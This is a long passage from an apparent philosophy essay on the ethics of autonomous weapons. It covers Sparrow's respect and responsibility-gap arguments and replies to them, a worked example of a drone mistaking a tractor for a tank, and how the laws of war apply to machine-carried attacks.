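The example of a trained dog suggests that this reply is too hasty. A dog chooses whom to bite, and nobody expects it to respect anyone. If a handler releases a dog to attack soldiers and it attacks a soldier, we would say that the handler used the dog to attack him. This supports Skerker and colleagues, because the dog's limited agency has not broken the link between the handler and the attack. Now suppose that the dog runs past the soldiers and attacks a postman because a man in a similar cap once beat it. The handler released the dog and may well be at fault, but the choice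 of the postman did not come from the handler in any useful sense.

The link breaks in this example because the handler's intention did not include the reason for selecting the victim. The dog's intelligence has little to do with it, since a clever dog that attacked only soldiers would transmit the handler's intention better than a stupid one. Similarly, even a very complex weapon can transmit its user's intention if it attacks what the user meant it to attack, for roughly the user's reasons. A tractor that a learned target profile mistakes for a tank is more like the postman. This gives Sparrow part of the support for the second argument, but it makes the problem one of unreliable or unreadable descriptions, and a weapon tested well enough would avoid that problem.

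Sparrow concedes that some autonomous weapons may have too little agency for any of this to matter. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow treats the Zaporizhzhia drone as roughly such a case, because people had chosen both gas cylinders and the station. "There's not an enormous amount of choice going on there," Sparrow says, and doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile seems to leave more choice to the machine. By Sparrow's account, its users fire it in the general direction of a group of enemy ships, and it picks the most valuable one. If several missiles fly together and one destroys that ship, the next missile targets the next most valuable.

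Under Nagel's principle, the attack on the petrol station is wrong anyway, and would be even with a pilot at the controls. Nagel thought that a state at war should aim at its enemy's military capacity and not strike through the everyday life of the enemy's civilians. An attack on the place where people fill their cars strikes through that everyday life.

Sparrow returns to the argument in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, which shifts the subject from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. Ethics & International Affairs (2026), which published the original article, has been inviting contributors to revisit its most cited work in light of what has changed. The shift to operations makes the tool reading harder to apply. The original dilemma involves one officer, one machine and one launch, so the machine is always somebody's tool. If software proposes the targets, assigns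 the weapons and orders the strikes in sequence, and many people each approve part of the plan, it may be hard to find anyone whose intention covers the person who dies.

### Contempt

Even if the commander is the killer, Sparrow thinks that killing by robot may express contempt for the enemy. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime because it shows disrespect, even though it causes no suffering. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and over time, so what respect requires is partly a matter of convention. Sparrow takes public hostility to killer robots as a sign that people already regard killing by robot as a way of treating human beings "like vermin". An army that used such a weapon would express disrespect even if its officers felt none. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a ban.

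Defenders of autonomous weapons say that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether an autonomous aircraft, a remote operator or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow has a good answer. If an officer uses the robot to kill, the officer's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile, and we can ask what using that weapon on someone expresses.

The premise about public opinion is much weaker. Sparrow relied on a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 55% of respondents opposed weapons that choose and fire on targets by themselves, including 39% who were strongly opposed. The survey didn't establish why they objected, and people may oppose such weapons because they expect them to malfunction. In a 2021 poll in 28 countries, about 61% were opposed, and when asked why, 66% of those opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill because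 this would cross a moral line. That is roughly 40% of everyone asked, a large minority but too few to show a shared convention.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

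The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, as Sparrow would predict. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. It is hard to imagine mutilating corpses getting ratings this high. These averages could still conceal a large minority who find the idea of the autonomous system revolting. The respondents were also judging a defence system, and would probably have given lower ratings to a machine that searched for people to kill.

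Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy, using statements that included the claim that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together. When the autonomous system was considered alone, opposition was associated with lower support, with a standardized coefficient of −0.17 (standardizing allows comparison between questions measured on different scales). The coefficient for believing that AI benefits society was 0.74. So people's view of this weapon depended much more on what they thought of AI in general than on the moral objection on which Sparrow's argument relies.

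Only about 5% of the variation in support for the six uses was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country. Members of a society share conventions about respect, such as how to behave at a funeral, but people in the same country mostly didn't share a view on these uses. However, the survey did not ask whether killing by robot shows contempt, and it left out Ukraine and Russia, where people have the most reason to have thought about the question.

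Even if the convention existed, it would be unclear how much weight it deserved. Some medieval knights thought it shameful to die by a crossbow bolt from a common soldier, and their objection was mostly snobbery. Better-founded conventions also have limits. An army should bury enemy dead according to the enemy's customs when it can, but nobody would want medics to leave wounded civilians to finish a burial. These duties express respect for people, which is also the reason for saving their lives. If autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians, an offence against convention would be a weak reason to forbid them.

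Sparrow allows that the revulsion may fade as the weapons become familiar, and that there is something unsettling about using a treaty to class a weapon as evil in itself. The reply is that people argued for years about chemical weapons before coming to see them as evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues fairly object that poison gas and napalm are cruel to the people they hit, while a shell fired by a robot hurts no more than one fired by a human. Sparrow's best hope may be that a ban would itself create the convention of regarding autonomous weapons as evil, but the ban would need some justification before that convention existed.

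### Is there a difference from accepted weapons?

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in their response to Sparrow, argue that the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory". They also consider a case in which sending ordinary soldiers would be permissible, but sending autonomous weapons would probably kill fewer civilians. They think sending the weapons would then be consistent with respect.

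The argument's weak step is generalizing from civilians to everyone. It establishes concern for the people the weapons spare, but Sparrow's complaint is about the soldiers they kill. Poisoning an enemy garrison's food might also spare a nearby town, but that would not make it a respectful way to kill soldiers. Sparrow made a similar reply, but it only blocks the inference from civilians to everyone. It does not show that death by autonomous weapon resembles poisoning.

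Their challenge to name a difference between autonomous weapons and older ones is harder to meet. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon may not know who the victim will be, but this is also true of cruise missiles. Nor is it new for the victim to be undetermined at launch, since mines also leave open whom they will kill. A weapon with a learned target profile does differ from both, because its user may be unable to tell what will set it off. This is a reason to worry about control, but it is not obvious that a poorly controlled weapon insults the enemy soldiers it correctly hits.

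Many people put the complaint in terms of dignity instead of respect. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues in Kantian terms that if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat persons. This argument assumes that the machine decides, which is the point in dispute. The article also holds that humans preserve respect when they decide on the basis of a machine's advice. Minab makes that hard to accept as a general rule, since a person who approves a line in a list may give no thought to the people at those coordinates.

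Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, finds the appeal to dignity inconclusive. Programming a weapon to kill civilians in order to frighten a government would certainly violate their dignity, because it would use their deaths as a means. But bombing them for the same purpose would be just as bad, so the use is repugnant rather than the weapon itself. The objection is harder to apply to enemy soldiers, who have no claim against intentional attack during combat and whose own state already uses them as instruments. Anyone who appeals to their dignity therefore has to explain what they can still demand, given that the enemy may lawfully shoot them.

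*Crimes of Dispassion*, by Schwarz and Renic, argues that the damage lies in the process. When commander, operator and target all become parts of a technical system, the people using it have less reason to see those they target as human, and their own moral agency weakens. This is partly a prediction about how people will behave, so evidence could support or refute it. It may well be true, but it applies to any system that reduces people to data entries, including one in which a human approves every strike. The argument also makes the wrong depend on how the weapons affect their users, so an army that prevented those effects would have answered the objection.

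### What soldiers owe one another

Purves and Jenkins called the difference illusory, but four years later they joined Skerker in looking for one and said they wanted to vindicate part of Sparrow's case.

The three start from the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal permission to attack and an equal liability to attack. They model this as a "martial contract". Everyone begins with a right not to be killed. People who volunteer as soldiers give up part of this right, in return for permission to attack enemy soldiers who have done the same. The argument then runs:

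1. Soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only in favour of agents who can weigh moral reasons and understand the value of a human life.
2. A machine cannot understand this, because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality.
3. A soldier cannot transfer a permission to something that is incapable of holding it.
4. So someone who deploys an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers breaks the contract with them, and thereby disrespects them.

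This explains better than Sparrow does why the soldiers would be the ones wronged. It also explains why they would be wronged even if the weapon were accurate. If a patient consents to an operation by one surgeon and another performs it without asking, the second surgeon has wronged the patient, even if they do it better.

Patients can tell us what they consent to, but soldiers never explicitly agreed to the martial contract, so the argument depends on what they would have agreed to. They might not insist on the first premise, because they might care far more about their chances of survival than about the inner life of whatever is shooting at them. A tank crew, for example, might rather face a machine that never fires at people who surrender than a tired gunner who has just lost a friend.

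The third premise also assumes that the commander transfers a permission to the machine. Nobody says that an artillery officer transfers a permission to a shell. The officer exercises the permission by firing the shell. If the drone is a tool, the commander still holds the permission and uses it, so there is no breach. The contract argument therefore faces the same dilemma as Sparrow's, and its defenders must explain why a sophisticated drone is more than a complicated shell.

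Skerker and colleagues set aside conscripts, who did not volunteer but make up a large share of the soldiers in many wars. They also know that many philosophers reject the moral equality of combatants because they think soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill those who resist them. They do not expect to convert such readers, but want to put into words an aversion that people who believe in the equality of soldiers may feel. For that purpose, the contract need not be sound, as long as soldiers or the public half-consciously believe in it.

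### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Purves and Jenkins, with Bradley Strawser, made a different case against autonomous weapons. They imagined a racist who longs to murder members of a certain group. The group's state invades his country, so he enlists and eagerly kills its soldiers while obeying the laws of war. Every person he kills is a legitimate target. Most of us still think something is wrong with his killing, because he does it for a terrible reason.

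It may matter why someone kills as well as whom. Christian thinkers such as Augustine and Aquinas held that a soldier's inner disposition counts. But acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, and perhaps consciousness, which Purves, Jenkins and Strawser thought machines lack. If the reason for killing matters, even a machine that always chose the right target could not choose it for the right reason, and its killings would always be deficient in at least this respect.

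Skerker and colleagues point out that a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either. The racist is disturbing because of his motives, so a machine without motives is a poor analogy for him. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also describe a soldier who feels nothing about the people he kills, which is a closer analogy. But our unease about him may come from what he might do next, or from the thought that a human being ought to feel something, and neither applies easily to a machine. If many soldiers kill from hatred or for revenge, a concern about bad motives might even favour replacing them with machines.

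The commander does have a reason, which in the example is to keep an armoured column from a bridge. If the drone is the commander's tool, then the killing is done for the commander's reason, just as a killing by artillery is. The argument therefore works only if whoever or whatever selects the individual target must have a reason.

A deeper disagreement is about whether the killer's reasons affect the permissibility of killing at all. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions. In one, permissibility depends on the intentions of the person using force. In the other, it depends on whether the target is liable to attack, for instance because he is responsible for an unjust threat. On the second view, the racist who shoots an invader is a bad man but does nothing impermissible. The example then supports a judgment about his character, which can't be extended to a machine because a machine has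 no character.

### The designers' choices

In "No Such Thing as Killer Robots" (2018), Michael Robillard objects that Sparrow's argument and that of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser both need a machine that makes genuine decisions yet cannot be responsible for them. He finds this incoherent. If a machine is a genuine agent, we should hold it responsible as we do other agents. If it isn't, what we call its decisions are those of the people who designed, programmed and deployed it. The weapon is then something like an institution that people have built into a physical object, and it raises the familiar problems of many people acting together rather than a new kind of moral problem.

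This is a useful correction, and it applies well to the Zaporizhzhia drone. Saying that the machine decided to attack a petrol station would leave out the people who trained and launched it.

But the designers did not necessarily decide everything just because the machine decided nothing. A bank's managers can write a rule that refuses a loan to anyone with an income below a certain figure. When the rule turns down a particular applicant, it seems fair to say that the managers decided this, although they had never heard of her, because they knew the rule and accepted that it would refuse people like her. The engineers whose program learned to treat one model of tractor as a tank never saw that rule, and would have rejected it if they had. Their choices of training pictures, threshold and tests caused the attack on the tractor, but a person can choose the cause of an event without choosing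 the event, as when someone throws a die.

So an attack can have a particular target that nobody decided on. When the drone destroys a tank in the column, the commander who sent it has killed the crew, having intended to kill whoever was in such a tank. When it destroys the tractor, the commander has caused a farmer's death by an act meant to kill someone else. The machine is not the killer in either case, at least while it is not a moral agent. The arguments from respect are hardest to dismiss in the cases between these two, where the target fits the words of the order but the commander would have called off the attack if they had seen it.

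### The chance to hold fire

Leveringhaus instead argues that people in such cases lose the chance to revise their decision to kill. A person with a rifle can change their mind until they shoot, but an autonomous weapon replaces human agency with "artificial agency" at the point where it applies force.

Soldiers sometimes revise a decision to kill. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell was waiting to shoot at the enemy when a man ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful and easy target. Orwell did not fire, partly because of the trousers. It is difficult to think of such a person simply as a fascist. No one writing a target profile would think to exclude men who are holding up their trousers, and such a rule would miss the point, because Orwell was responding to a sudden sense of what he was looking at. The Strategy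 Bridge likewise stresses that people can choose out of mercy not to kill, even when killing would be permissible.

This argument does not depend on a theory about who the killer is. It assumes only that the chance to spare someone is valuable and that launching an autonomous weapon gives up that chance. It therefore shows only that there is a reason against such weapons, which other reasons may outweigh.

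The argument's weakest point is that many accepted weapons also remove the chance to spare a target. A gunner cannot recall a shell once it is fired, and one firing over a hill never sees the people he is firing at. Leveringhaus accepts that the argument does not show that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant, and thinks their unpredictability is the more serious problem at present. Human discretion can also do harm, because a soldier who can decide to spare a lawful target can also decide to shoot a prisoner.

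Still, the difference in degree can be large. A shell is in the air for perhaps half a minute, so little can change after the gunner fires. The crew of the tank-hunting drone gives up control for two hours and cannot see the target at the end, when a reason for mercy is most likely to appear. A crew that kept a video link and could order the drone to abort would give up much less, even if the drone did all the searching.

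In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported how such a link allowed a Russian soldier to surrender. He was alone in a trench near Bakhmut and pleaded for his life with gestures to the Ukrainian drones that had been attacking him. The people watching the video decided to spare him and dropped a note telling him to follow a drone, which he did until he reached the Ukrainian lines. Nobody was watching during the autonomous drone test that Kokhanovskyy described, which took place near the same town.

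## Who is to blame when a weapon hits something nobody chose?

A commander sends a tank-hunting drone into a square of farmland that scouts had reported clear of civilians an hour earlier. A farmer then drives a tractor in by a side track. The drone mistakes the tractor for a tank and destroys it, killing the farmer. Nobody wanted this death or lied, and no part of the drone broke.

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) separates easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, a programmer deliberately makes a weapon attack civilians and is clearly to blame. In a hard case, like the tractor, a weapon does harm although no human intended it or was careless. If nobody can fairly be blamed for that harm, philosophers say there is a responsibility gap.

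The farmer's family may want someone to blame, meaning someone who acted wrongly and deserves their anger. They may want someone to be answerable, which means having to explain what happened and why the attack seemed justified. Or they may want someone to be liable, which here means having to pay. Someone can be one of these without being the others. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may be blameless but still have to explain the crash to the police, and an insurer may still have to pay the victims. Criminal guilt is separate, since it usually requires a particular state of mind.

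### The argument for a gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is mostly about machines such as lifts and robot dogs. We usually hold a machine's user responsible if the machine behaves as its manual describes, and its maker responsible if it doesn't. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user has control because the manual describes what the machine will do, but no manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its makers could not have predicted this, and its owners did nothing wrong.

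Three years later, Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots*. Put together, the argument runs:

1. A person is to blame for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The designers lacked this control and foresight, because the weapon's behaviour depends on what it has learned and where it is.
3. The commander lacked them too, because the weapon picked the target.
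4. The machine is not to blame, because it has no moral understanding and nobody can punish it.
5. If the designers, the commander and the machine are not to blame, nobody is.
6. It is wrong to fight with weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is to blame.
7. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Matthias would stop after step 5, believing that society cannot do without learning machines and will have to find new ways of assigning responsibility. Steps 6 and 7 come from Sparrow, who thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and the reasons for the killing.

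Few people dispute step 4 for present weapons. An army could scrap a drone, but Sparrow points out that this is not punishment unless the drone can suffer. If a machine could suffer as we do, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it in a soldier's place.

The argument applies less clearly to the tractor. In Sparrow's main example, an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs soldiers it knows to be surrendering, for reasons of its own. The drone misclassified a vehicle and had no reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that its behaviour is hard to predict, using it may be like firing artillery that can land off target, and the officer who fires remains responsible. So Sparrow might well reject step 3 in the tractor's case.

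Matthias's version requires only unpredictability, so it does cover the tractor. But it sets a very high standard of foresight. In a footnote, Matthias says statistics don't help assign responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. Yet we often blame people for harms they could foresee only as a probability. A drunk driver who hits someone is to blame, even without having known who would be on the road or whether anyone would be.

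### Blaming whoever launched it

The commander is the obvious person to blame, and several replies deny step 3. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person has pressed a button. When a part is missing, the robots alter the design and build a car nobody ordered. Calderonio argues that they were still only executing a program a person had started. Sparrow had compared a weapon's programmers to parents, who stop being responsible for children who have left home. Calderonio answers that a machine never becomes independent in this way, because it always needs someone to activate it. A commander could have left the weapon switched off, and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

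Calderonio is right that the commander made a choice, but pressing the button doesn't determine how much blame the commander deserves. Pressing it was necessary for the farmer's death, but so was manufacturing the drone's battery. The commander is to blame only if there was reason to expect such a mistake, or to take more care, and the button press doesn't show whether there was. It can also be unclear whose press counts. For example, one officer might switch on an automatic gun in January and hand it over to three successors who each leave it running. Calderonio acknowledges that it may be too much to blame the person who pressed the button for everything when the machine does something unforeseeable, and that the argument may reduce the responsibility gap without eliminating it.

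In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) focuses instead on what the commander understood. Filler argues that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to use it. It is also wrong to use a weapon in a setting where nobody can understand how it will behave. Filler therefore blames the commander for using an unpredictable weapon, while the third step accepts unpredictability as an excuse.

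Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reach a similar view through one of Sparrow's own comparisons. Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices but are too young to be fully responsible for them, so nobody is fully responsible when they kill civilians. Simpson and Müller think that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is undoubtedly to blame for their killings, and so are his adult lieutenants. Likewise, someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive.

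These replies work well if the commander knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unfit for the job. But even then, taking a risk is a lesser wrong than killing. Suppose 25 commanders carelessly launch the same kind of drone, and one of the drones kills a farmer. All 25 took the same risk, so it's hard to see why the unlucky one should be much more to blame than the rest. We can blame them all for carelessness, but none of them recognized a farmer and shot him, as a soldier might. The mismatch between the harm and the blame is worse in Sparrow's example, where prisoners are massacred and perhaps nobody did anything worse than be careless.

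This mismatch also occurs in dangerous driving, and it does not show that any blame is unaccounted for. If nobody murdered the farmer, nobody should be blamed for murder. Still, launching an autonomous weapon instead of firing a shot weakens a restraint on soldiers. Part of what keeps a soldier from shooting a farmer is knowing that it would be murder, and that knowledge is much less of a deterrent to someone who is only accepting a small chance of an accident.

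### Sharing the blame

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that the gap arises because the machine, its developers and its operators all have a part in the decision, so no single one of them can definitively be held responsible. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that nobody is to blame, since several people can be to blame for one death. Those who divide responsibility among several parties therefore deny step 5, or at least its assumption that we must find one culprit or none.

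Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, thinks armies already know how to assign responsibility for such mistakes. Captor, an American mine from the 1970s, lay under the sea and launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Every such system makes some mistakes, so the navy was responsible for putting Captor where few civilian ships would pass. Responsibility for the drone can be divided in the same way. Its designers are responsible for flaws they could have found, the ministry that bought it for checking their tests, and the commander for deciding where and when to use it.

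Schieman's main example is a human soldier, an American named Steven Green, who told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander during the Iraq war that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His superiors left him on duty, and he and other soldiers raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her, her parents and her little sister. Schieman argues that Green's superiors were to blame for keeping such a man armed, and that their blame does not reduce Green's own guilt. By the same reasoning, a commander who uses a weapon known to be unable to tell civilians from soldiers is to blame for using it, even if others are also to blame.

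But the comparison also illustrates Sparrow's worry. If a machine had killed the family, the superiors would still be to blame, but nobody would bear Green's share of the guilt. Schieman would assign that share to the people who sent the machine. Schieman answers the objection that this may be unfair to commanders with "so much the worse for fairness", arguing that command has always been a heavy burden.

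That answer is acceptable for some purposes. Filler notes that the US Navy relieves a captain of command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. The rule gives captains a strong reason to train their crews well. However, the navy can apply it without showing that the captain deserves anyone's anger. A strict rule can settle who must answer for a death even when that person is innocent.

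*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, suggests that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do. This drops the requirement that the responsible person controlled what happened. The farmer's family would have someone who must explain and perhaps pay. But the proposal has the same limit, because agreeing to take the blame does not put the signatory at fault, just as a father who promises to take the blame for his son's driving does not become a bad driver.

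Sharing responsibility may also make people feel less to blame, though it doesn't in itself reduce their blame, since two people who plan a murder together are both fully guilty. Filler describes how a targeting system splits a lethal decision into gathering data, classifying, scoring and recommending, so that everyone involved can think of themselves as a technician. A commander can then say, "I did not choose to kill; the system certified the risk as acceptable." The intelligence behind the Minab strike may have gone unchecked for a similar reason.

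*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) counts it as an advantage that autonomous weapons would spread responsibility. Young soldiers now carry much of the moral burden of a nation's wars, and some of it would pass to others, such as defence contractors. It seems fair that the people who design and buy weapons should carry more. But the burden passes to them only if they feel it. If the soldier is no longer troubled about a farmer the weapon hit, and the contractor's managers never hear of him, then nobody carries the burden of what happened to him.

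### Deaths that nobody is to blame for

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths, but deny that this makes autonomous weapons wrong to use. They start with the example of a bridge. Engineers must build it to a certain standard, an inspector must check it, and drivers must obey its weight limit. A driver who takes a seven-tonne lorry over a five-tonne bridge is to blame if it collapses. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood that comes once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, nobody may be to blame, because making it strong enough would have taken money from more useful things.

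"Projected Intent and the Delegation of Lethal Decisions to Autonomous Weapons" defines a system's tolerance level as the reliability we can fairly demand of it. By this standard, engineers are to blame if they fail to build a weapon to that level, commanders if they use it outside its limits, and governments if they fail to regulate it. If all of them do their jobs, some civilian deaths may remain for which no one is to blame. This follows from the definition, since the tolerance level is the reliability that morality requires, and nobody is to blame for not doing more than that. The important question is therefore how high to set the level.

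"Projected Intent and the Delegation of Lethal Decisions to Autonomous Weapons" requires that the weapon expose enemy civilians to less risk than an army of humans would, and to as little risk as the technology allows. It uses an example from the philosopher James Lenman to explain why a low total of deaths is not enough. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another almost removes the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, and only 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but the million could fairly object that their risk was raised to make others safer.

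Simpson and Müller argue that we should compare the risk civilians face from autonomous weapons with the risk they would face from ordinary troops. If autonomous weapons lower that risk, civilians gain too, though soldiers gain more. This is their reply to the objection that autonomous weapons work like the second policy, because they take soldiers out of danger and leave civilians in it.

That is persuasive if the risk is lower for every civilian. But a drone whose learned target profile always mistakes one model of tractor for a tank may lower the risk only on average, because the owners of that tractor are in much greater danger than they would be with human gunners. They are then in the position of Lenman's unlucky million. So by Simpson and Müller's own standard, an army that knows about this flaw may not use the drone, however much it lowers the average risk.

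Sparrow also accepts that war contains accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons for which such accidents are typical. So the disagreement is partly about how often they would happen. If nobody is to blame for one death in a thousand, these weapons resemble bridges. But if most of the civilians they kill die this way, those deaths are hard to call accidents, because governments would be choosing a method of war knowing it would produce them.

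### The farm vehicle again

In the original case, everyone took care. Suppose the designers tested the drone on 300 civilian vehicles and it made no mistakes. A drone that mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred would still pass that test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so honest testers can approve a drone that goes on to kill a farmer. By Matthias's reasoning, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would agree if the drone met a fair standard and the commander used it within its limits. Calderonio would still blame the commander, and Filler would first ask how well the commander understood the drone. Nobody seems to have done anything wrong here, so it is probably best to say that no one is to blame, though changing a single fact can alter that conclusion.

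Suppose first that the manual says the drone mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The designers have been honest about the flaw, and Sparrow agrees that this passes responsibility to those who use the weapon anyway. The commander might reply that the scouts had found no civilians. But scouts are sometimes wrong. If one such report in five is out of date, and there are then about ten civilian vehicles in the square, the drone will on average attack

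0.2 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.04

civilian vehicles per launch, or one in every 25 launches. A commander who could have worked this out cannot say that nobody could foresee the farmer's death. The launch may still have been justified, if the tanks were about to overrun a town and there was no better weapon. If it was a quiet week at harvest time, the commander was reckless. Knowing the error rate makes the commander responsible for weighing the risk, and whether the commander is to blame depends on how well they did it.

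Now suppose the tests had revealed the 2%, but the manufacturer reported no mistakes. Most of the blame moves to whoever falsified the report, and some to any official who should have noticed. The commander relied on the report in good faith and is not to blame unless there were warning signs, such as complaints from other units. This holds even if the commander would have launched knowing the truth, because the manufacturer's lie took away the commander's chance to weigh the risk.

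Finally, suppose the drone was as good as its tests suggested until the night before, when a contractor installed new software. It now finds more tanks, but it also mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for them, and nobody told the commander. In Matthias's terms, the manual no longer describes the machine, so the commander never received control of it. The blame belongs to whoever released the update without a warning, or whoever received the warning and did not pass it on. In this case, each person's share of the blame is most likely to be small. The contractor may have posted a notice, the depot may have assumed that units read such notices, and the unit's technician may have filed it unread, all of which are minor, ordinary lapses. The army's leaders are probably more to blame than any of these people if they let contractors alter weapons without the commander's signature.

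| What changes | Who is most to blame | Who can best explain | Who should pay the family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing; everyone was careful | Probably nobody | The commander | The attacking state |
| The manual gives a 2% error rate | The commander, if the risk was not worth taking | The commander | The attacking state |
| The maker hid the 2% | Whoever falsified the report | The maker and the officials who accepted the report | The attacking state, which can then claim from the maker |
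| An update caused the 2% | Whoever failed to pass on the warning, and leaders who allowed such updates | The contractor and whoever manages the army's software | The attacking state, perhaps with a claim against the contractor |

The commander presses the same button in all four versions, but seems less to blame if the manufacturer had deceived them. Blame therefore seems to depend on more than pressing the button.

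### Explaining and paying

The attacking state pays in every row because the family should not have to wait while others settle who was at fault. Simpson and Müller accept that someone can owe compensation without being to blame. A drug company may rightly sell a useful malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate, and still owe those patients compensation. Matthias describes taxes and insurance as ways for society to bear the cost of accidents that are no one's fault.

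In practice, victims of war have much less protection than victims of traffic accidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* contrasts armed forces with carmakers such as Volvo, which intend to accept full liability for accidents their self-driving cars cause. "You don't really have liability in war," says Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies military robots. The US military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but that alone would not compensate the farmer's family. Governments could close this part of the gap by promising to pay whenever an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, even if the question of blame is unresolved.

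Machines may make it easier to explain a death. A drone could record the image it saw, the score it gave the tractor, the version of its software, and who launched it and when. A gunner's memory would be much poorer. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, even expects such weapons to make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. Logs would be most useful in the case of the software update, because they would show at once that the drone was running a program the commander did not know about.

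Filler warns that "traceability is not accountability". A log can show how a system arrived at its output, but a person still has to answer for using it. With a learned target profile, the log might show that the tractor scored 0.91 against a threshold of 0.90, but not why. A single strike also doesn't show whether the weapon was good enough. Simpson and Müller make this point about the malaria drug. One patient's hallucinations could be the rare side effect that everyone had accepted, or a sign that the drug is much worse than its makers said. Investigators can only tell which by looking at the records of many patients, so an army would need to keep and compare the logs of all its strikes.

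A log can also lead people to blame the wrong person. It records who pressed the button, but is unlikely to include the general who demanded twice as many strikes or the minister who cut the testing budget. Filler fears that senior leaders will plead ignorance while their subordinates are held responsible. One remedy would be to have commanders write down before each launch how old the scouts' report is, what error rate they expect, and why the target is worth the risk. This would take a few minutes, and the farmer's family could learn more from it about why he died than from the drone's records.

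Even a good record of an attack is of little use unless somebody is willing to take responsibility for the attack. Drones that explode on impact may destroy their logs, and an army can keep secret whatever survives. Investigators could not tell from the computer they recovered in Zaporizhzhia who had decided to attack fuel stations, and nobody in Russia has publicly taken responsibility.

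## Can the law punish a person for an attack that a machine carried out?

The laws of war impose duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the targets are military, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to refrain from disproportionate attacks. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) cites the US military's law-of-war manual for the point that such rules bind persons, not weapons. A drone that destroys a farmer's tractor therefore breaks no law itself, so a court has to ask whether the people who sent it did.

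### How many attacks is that?

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. This rarely matters with a rifle. But suppose a drone with six small bombs hunts for military vehicles for two hours. The launch could count as a single attack, or each bomb could count as a separate one.

Whether a flight that drops six bombs counts as one attack or six affects proportionality. Say the first bomb destroys a missile launcher with nobody nearby, and each of the other five destroys an empty army lorry and kills a passer-by. Five civilian deaths might not be excessive for a missile launcher and five lorries. One death for one empty lorry probably is excessive, and that happened five times. A commander who counts the whole flight as one attack can use a valuable target to excuse strikes that nobody would have ordered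 separately. Article 51 of the Protocol prevents some of this because it forbids bombarding clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one.

Counting every bomb as an attack has a different problem, because no human decided on the fourth bomb in particular. It would be absurd if Article 57 therefore bound nobody, so the most sensible reading seems to be that the commander decided on all six strikes at launch, and that each had to be acceptable by itself.

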